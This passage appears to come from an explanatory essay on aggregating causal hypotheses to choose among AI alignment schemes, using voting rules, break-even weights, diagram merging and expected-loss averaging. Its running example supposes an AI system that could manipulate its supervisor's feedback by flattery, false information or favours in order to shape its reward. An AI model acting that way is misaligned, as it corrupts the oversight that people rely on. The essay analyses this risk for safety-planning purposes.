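Options that people rank together may or may not be similar. In a survey of 5,000 people about ten types of sushi, 38.5 per cent ranked egg and cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian options, next to each other. But in a French presidential poll in Grenoble, 26.6 per cent ranked Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Benoît Hamon and Emmanuel Macron together, although their politics ranged from left to centre-right. Like these candidates, C and O were accidental clones in the original rankings.

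Sorting a whole list into groups of near-clones is harder. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, distinguish three kinds of group:

- **Independent clones** are neighbours for at least a given number of voters, who may differ from group to group.
- **Approximate clones** are close together in every ranking, with at most q outsiders between them.
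- **Subelection clones** are neighbours for the same voters in every group.

For all three kinds, deciding whether a list can be divided into a given number of groups of limited size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. For approximate and independent clones, dividing a list into single schemes and pairs is easy, but allowing groups of three makes the problem hard. It remains hard with only 17 voters for approximate clones and 14 for independent clones. For subelection clones, even pairs are hard in general, but the problem is manageable with few voters because a computer can try every combination of them. The problem is also manageable for approximate clones if q is small. For large practical cases, Faliszewski and colleagues recommend general optimisation software.

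A vote on alignment schemes will usually be small enough to avoid these difficulties. Three hypotheses form only seven non-empty combinations, and a computer can check all 115,975 ways to divide ten schemes into groups. The modeller can then remove each member of a suspicious pair in turn and repeat the count.

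## When the winner depends on how the diagrams were counted

A modeller can recount after a small change to find near-clones, and also to check how much the result of a finished vote depends on the choices of diagrams, weights and schemes.

### A test for a finished vote

The vote starts with weights of 0.40 for H1 (R > C > O), 0.35 for H2 (C > O > R) and 0.25 for H3 (O > C > R). The modeller makes one change at a time, recounts and records the winner. When H1's weight changes, H2 and H3 keep their ratio of 35 to 25.

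| Change | Plurality | Borda | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | C | C |
| Draw H1 four times, sharing its 0.40 | R | C | C |
| Add or remove an idle refinement | R | C | C |
| Merge H2 and H3, keeping H2's ranking | C | C | C |
| Merge H2 and H3, keeping H3's ranking | O | O | O |
| Lower H1's weight to 0.35 | C | C | C |
| Raise H1's weight to 0.55 | R | C | R |
| Rule out H3 | R | C | R |
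| Add a clone that takes half of R's first places | C | C | C |
| Add two clones of R directly below it | R | R | C |
| Remove O | C | C | C |
| Record only whether a scheme admits any unwanted incentive | R | C | R |

Duplicate diagrams and idle refinements should never change the winner. If they do, the modeller has somewhere given votes to diagrams instead of hypotheses. Clone schemes should not change the winner either, but here only ranked pairs is unaffected by them. The modeller should repeat these checks for every hypothesis and scheme.

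The other changes involve real differences of opinion, so they may reasonably change the result. Merging H2 and H3 has the largest effect. The two hypotheses lead to different rankings of C and O, so the winner depends on which ranking is kept. Under the earlier test of sameness, they count as separate because an experiment could distinguish them.

Trying changes in pairs is also useful. C still wins under ranked pairs if H1's weight rises to 0.45 or if new evidence counts against H3 by two to one, but with both changes H1 has 0.51 of the weight and R wins.

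### Break-even weights

Instead of trying a few weights, the modeller can calculate where the winner changes. Let w be the weight of H1. H2 then has 7(1 − w)/12 and H3 has 5(1 − w)/12. R wins

- under plurality if w > 7(1 − w)/12, which means w > 7/19 ≈ 0.368,
- head-to-head if w > 0.50,
- under Borda if 2w > w + 19(1 − w)/12, which means w > 19/31 ≈ 0.613.

At the current weight of 0.40, R only just wins under plurality. It needs another 0.10 to win head-to-head and 0.21 to win under Borda.

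The head-to-head threshold is the most dependable of the three because H2 and H3 both rank R last, so the split of weight between them doesn't affect it. Depending on that split, the plurality threshold ranges from 0.33 to 0.50 and the Borda threshold from 0.50 to 0.67.

Break-even weights also show how much evidence would change the winner. After the experiment that publishes some answers and withholds others, C remains the head-to-head winner unless the result is more than three times as likely under H3 as under the other hypotheses, or less than one-fifth as likely. O wins in the first case and R in the second. R can benefit from evidence against H3 because H3 ranks R last.

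Statisticians use a similar threshold for causal assumptions. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) allows an assumption to fail for up to a share θ of the population and calculates the tightest possible bounds on a causal effect. For example, analysts of an experiment that encourages randomly chosen people to take a treatment may assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do. Setting θ = 0.05 allows up to 5 per cent of people to do the opposite. The "robustness value" is the smallest θ at which the bounds no longer show whether the effect is positive or negative.

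The method also covers assumptions that an arrow is missing, such as H1's assumption that no arrow runs from the system's answers to the supervisor's feedback. With suitable data, a modeller could ask what share of supervisors would have to be open to influence before R stopped being the best choice. That may be easier to judge than the probability of H1.

### What to publish

Readers need enough information to repeat the count with their own opinions. The modeller should publish

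- the hypotheses, with all their diagrams and a definition of every variable,
- the test for merging diagrams, and any doubtful cases,
- the weights, who set them and what evidence they used,
- the list of unwanted incentives and the rule for breaking ties,
- the voting rule, the break-even weights and the table of recounts.

A reader who thinks H1 has a probability of 0.55 can then see that R wins head-to-head and C wins under Borda, without persuading the modeller to change the weights. The modeller should settle the weights and the merging test before calculating any rankings. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a combination that favours a particular scheme.

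### Reporting more than one scheme

If the winner changes within the range of weights that reasonable people hold, the modeller can report a set of schemes. A scheme leaves the set only if the same rival defeats it under every choice of weights in that range. The Schulze method's definition of a defeat works best here because it ensures that at least one scheme always remains.

Suppose any weight for H1 between 0.30 and 0.55 is acceptable. C defeats R at the lower end of the range and R defeats C at the upper end, so both stay. C defeats O throughout the range, with at least 0.70 of the weight, so O drops out. The modeller can't name a single winner, but the choice between C and R depends on whether H1 is more likely than not, which researchers can investigate next.

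### Merging diagrams before ranking

Voting treats the diagrams as competing descriptions, although they may describe different parts of the same world. Suppose one diagram shows that a system's answers change the supervisor's beliefs, and another shows that those beliefs affect the feedback and the reward. Neither diagram contains the whole path from answer to reward, so R passes the path test in both. Joining the diagrams completes the path and reveals an incentive to manipulate the supervisor. No voting rule could detect this incentive, because it doesn't appear in any of the ballots.

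*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) explains when two causal models can be joined. In one example, an expert's model leads from a police arrest policy to domestic violence and then to arrests. A second model leads from violence to arrests, then to their social consequences, and then to repeated violence. Only the merged model connects the arrest policy to repeated violence.

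Their models include an equation for each variable as well as arrows. Two models are compatible if, for every variable X they share, one of them describes the causes of X at least as fully as the other. In the strictest version, the fuller model must meet three conditions:

- The direct causes of X in the simpler model are the nearest of that model's variables upstream of X in the fuller model. The fuller model may place extra variables in between.
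- Outside influences reach X in the fuller model only through those direct causes.
- If we fix all the other shared variables at the same values, both models give X the same value.

The merged model takes its equation for X from the fuller model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no cycles and preserves what each model implies about its own variables. Under a weaker version of compatibility, influences that only one model includes can stay at default values.

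The drawings of H1 can be merged in this way if their optional variables bring in no outside influences. If one drawing contains the supervisor's judgement and another contains the news report, the merged diagram contains both. H1 and H2 are incompatible because only one of them allows the system to influence the feedback.

For incompatible models, Alrajeh and colleagues calculate a probability for each possible merger. If expert i is right with probability pᵢ, and the experts are independent, the probability that exactly the experts in group I are right is

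∏ᵢ∈I pᵢ × ∏ⱼ∉I (1 − pⱼ).

The method discards groups of experts whose models are incompatible and rescales the probabilities of the remaining groups to add up to 1. In an example about the causes of famine, Expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while Expert 2 thinks that it causes famine directly and does not affect yields. Expert 3 adds government corruption as a cause of conflict, which is compatible with Expert 2's model but not with Expert 1's. The experts' probabilities of being right are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively.

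| Experts who are right | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

Merging the models of Experts 2 and 3 gives Expert 3's model, which therefore has a total probability of about 0.54. A modeller could rank the alignment schemes under each merged model and weight each ranking by that model's probability.

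However, this method does not solve the problem of duplicates. If a fourth expert submits an exact copy of Expert 1's model, also with a probability of 0.4, the total for that model rises from 0.14 to 0.31. The modeller therefore still has to remove redrawn diagrams first.

Alrajeh and colleagues also divide models into parts, so that a disagreement about one part does not prevent merging the rest. In both H2 and H3, for instance, the system can influence the supervisor. A modeller could merge that part and leave open only whether answers affect the events they forecast.

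### Voting on each arrow

Another way to get a single diagram is to let the experts vote on each arrow. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, prove that if there are at least three variables, no rule for combining diagrams meets all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every combination of diagrams without cycles.
- **Acyclicity:** the combined diagram never contains a cycle.
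- **Unbiasedness:** whether the combined diagram has an arrow from X to Y depends only on which experts include that arrow, and the rule favours neither including it nor leaving it out.
- **Non-dictatorship:** the combined diagram is not always the one drawn by a particular expert.

Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose three experts draw these chains:

- crop yields → famine → conflict
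- famine → conflict → crop yields
- conflict → crop yields → famine

The arrows yields → famine, famine → conflict and conflict → yields each have two of the three votes. Together they form a loop, although no expert's diagram contains a loop.

Bradley and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid cycles. If the experts agree on the order in which events happen, and causes always come before effects, no cycle can arise. This often works for AI systems, since an answer usually comes before the feedback on it. Cycles among m variables are also impossible if the rule requires more than (m − 1)/m of the votes for each arrow, or more than three quarters for four variables. But few arrows may then get enough votes.

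A third option is to consider the arrows in a fixed order and reject any that would complete a cycle. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, start with the arrows closest to the variable they want to predict. The order can affect the result, as Bradley and colleagues warn, so whoever chooses it has some power over the combined diagram.

Even without cycles, voting on arrows can hide a danger that all the experts recognise. Suppose three experts agree that a system can influence its supervisor's feedback, but one thinks it would do so by flattery, another by giving false information and the third by doing favours. Each path gets one vote out of three, so a majority vote deletes them all, and the combined diagram shows no incentive to influence the feedback. Bradley and colleagues give an abstract example of this problem but do not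 offer a solution.

Merging compatible models avoids this result because it never rejects an arrow by vote. Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method meets every condition of the theorem except neutral treatment of arrows, a condition they consider unreasonable. That assessment seems a little generous, since the merger is undefined for incompatible models. They avoid the theorem largely by keeping such models separate and giving each a probability.

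### Averaging losses instead of counting ranks

Merging diagrams still leaves a modeller with rankings, and rankings don't show how much worse one scheme is than another. Suppose we can put numbers on the harm or lost usefulness that each scheme would cause:

| Hypothesis | Loss from R | Loss from C | Loss from O |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| H3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

These invented losses agree with the original rankings. With four diagrams of H1 and one each of H2 and H3, R beats C by 4–2. But R's expected loss is (4 × 0 + 10 + 10)/6 ≈ 3.33, compared with (4 × 1 + 0 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.83 for C and 1.50 for O. R wins the vote because it is slightly better than C in four diagrams, although it is much worse in the other two.

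Averaging reduces the effect of duplicates here but does not remove it. R would have the lowest expected loss if someone drew H1 at least 20 times, and five optional variables, each included or left out, allow 32 drawings. Losses therefore need the same hypothesis weights as votes. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for H1, H2 and H3, the expected losses are 6.00 for R, 0.65 for C and 1.15 for O. If H2 and H3 keep their ratio, R has the lowest expected loss only when H1's weight exceeds about 0.906.

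Averaging removes the problem of clone schemes, because a scheme's expected loss does not depend on which other schemes are on the list. It also avoids the inconsistency of ranked pairs and the Schulze method, because expected losses add up just as Borda scores do.

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) supports averaging over causal structures when their probabilities are reliable. In one example, people who take part in a job training programme are more likely to find work. Training may improve their prospects, or people with better prospects may be more likely to seek training. Expanding the programme helps only in the first case. The usual approach is to choose the more likely explanation and act as if it were certain. Kaptein instead chooses the action with the lowest expected loss across both explanations.

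He proves that this is optimal if the probabilities and the rest of the model are correct, which follows almost directly from the definition of expected loss. The simulations are more informative because they estimate the probabilities from data. Over 6,400 runs with between 10 and 500 observations each, averaging lowered the loss by a mean of 0.103. The improvement was 0.144 with one method of estimating the direction of the arrow and 0.062 with another. It was larger for small samples, where the direction was less certain, and fell by about half when interventions became more expensive.

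These simulations cover only two variables, and Kaptein designed the data so that the methods could detect the direction. We have no comparable data on whether future AI systems will influence their supervisors. Kaptein also warns that choosing the more likely structure may work better if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

His example of failure is less worrying, because it is an objection to averaging the actions. Two structures call for opposite actions, and a compromise fails under both. A modeller who averages the losses instead would see that the compromise is bad and reject it. In any case, there is usually no scheme halfway between R and C.

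In the running example, choosing the most likely hypothesis means choosing H1 and therefore R. Plurality also selects R, because a different proposal ranks first under each hypothesis.

### Bounds over many diagrams

If nobody trusts the probabilities, the modeller can report the best and worst outcomes over all plausible diagrams. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for estimates of causal effects. Experts list the arrows they are sure about and those they can rule out, and the method finds the smallest and largest effects among all the directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) that remain.

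In an example with four variables, three arrows are certain and three more are possible. The possible arrows give eight combinations, but three of these create a cycle, so five graphs remain. That is few enough to estimate the effect in each. For larger problems, Padh and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice for each arrow with a continuous search that penalises cycles. They report that, on simulated and real data, their bounds were narrow and reliably contained the true effect. The method assumes that the data include all relevant variables.

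Copying a graph cannot change the bounds, since a copy adds no new smallest or largest value. In the table of losses, R ranges from 0 to 10, C from 0 to 1 and O from 0 to 2. C therefore has the smallest worst-case loss, regardless of the weights or the number of copies of H1.

But bounds give a far-fetched diagram as much influence as a likely one. If someone adds a hypothesis under which C's loss is 20 and the other two schemes cause no loss, O has the smallest worst-case loss, even if that hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The modeller therefore still has to judge which diagrams are probable enough to include.

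### Should we vote or average?

The main argument for voting is that it requires no common scale of harm. It is hard to say how many slightly less useful forecasts are as bad as one manipulated supervisor. Multiplying the losses under H1 by 10 leaves every ranking the same, but in the case with four diagrams of H1 it raises the expected loss of C to 6.83, so R, still at 3.33, becomes the better choice. Anyone who uses expected losses therefore has to defend the scale.

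Rescaling the losses under each hypothesis so that the worst scheme always scores 1 does not solve the problem, because adding a useless scheme can then change which of two good schemes wins. With four diagrams of H1, R narrowly wins after rescaling, with 0.333 to 0.350 for C. If someone adds a scheme with a loss of 10 under every hypothesis, C's rescaled loss under H1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and C wins with 0.083.

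Averaging is also sensitive to extreme claims. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 10,000 for C would add 10 to C's expected loss. In a vote, the same hypothesis has only 0.001 of the weight. Voting therefore limits the effect of exaggerated losses, but it can also leave a small chance of catastrophe with almost no effect on the result.

However, voting rules still involve judgements about the size of losses. The Borda count gives the same result as assigning losses of 0, 1 and 2 to first, second and third place under every hypothesis and averaging them. It treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, and as equally important under H1, H2 and H3. That is a poor approximation if R's failure under H2 and H3 is a disaster.

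Often the modeller only needs a rough idea of the losses. Suppose R's loss under H2 and H3 is L instead of 10, and the other losses stay the same. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, R's expected loss is 0.60L and C's is 0.65, so C is better whenever L is above about 1.08. Even with four diagrams of H1 and equal votes, C is better whenever L is above 2.5. People can therefore agree on C without defending the number 10, as long as they agree that a system with an incentive to manipulate its supervisor is somewhat worse than using C when R would have been safe.

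Averaging is better if people can agree on comparisons of this kind. If they can't, a vote with published break-even weights is a reasonable substitute, as long as the modeller separately reports any scheme that could fail disastrously.
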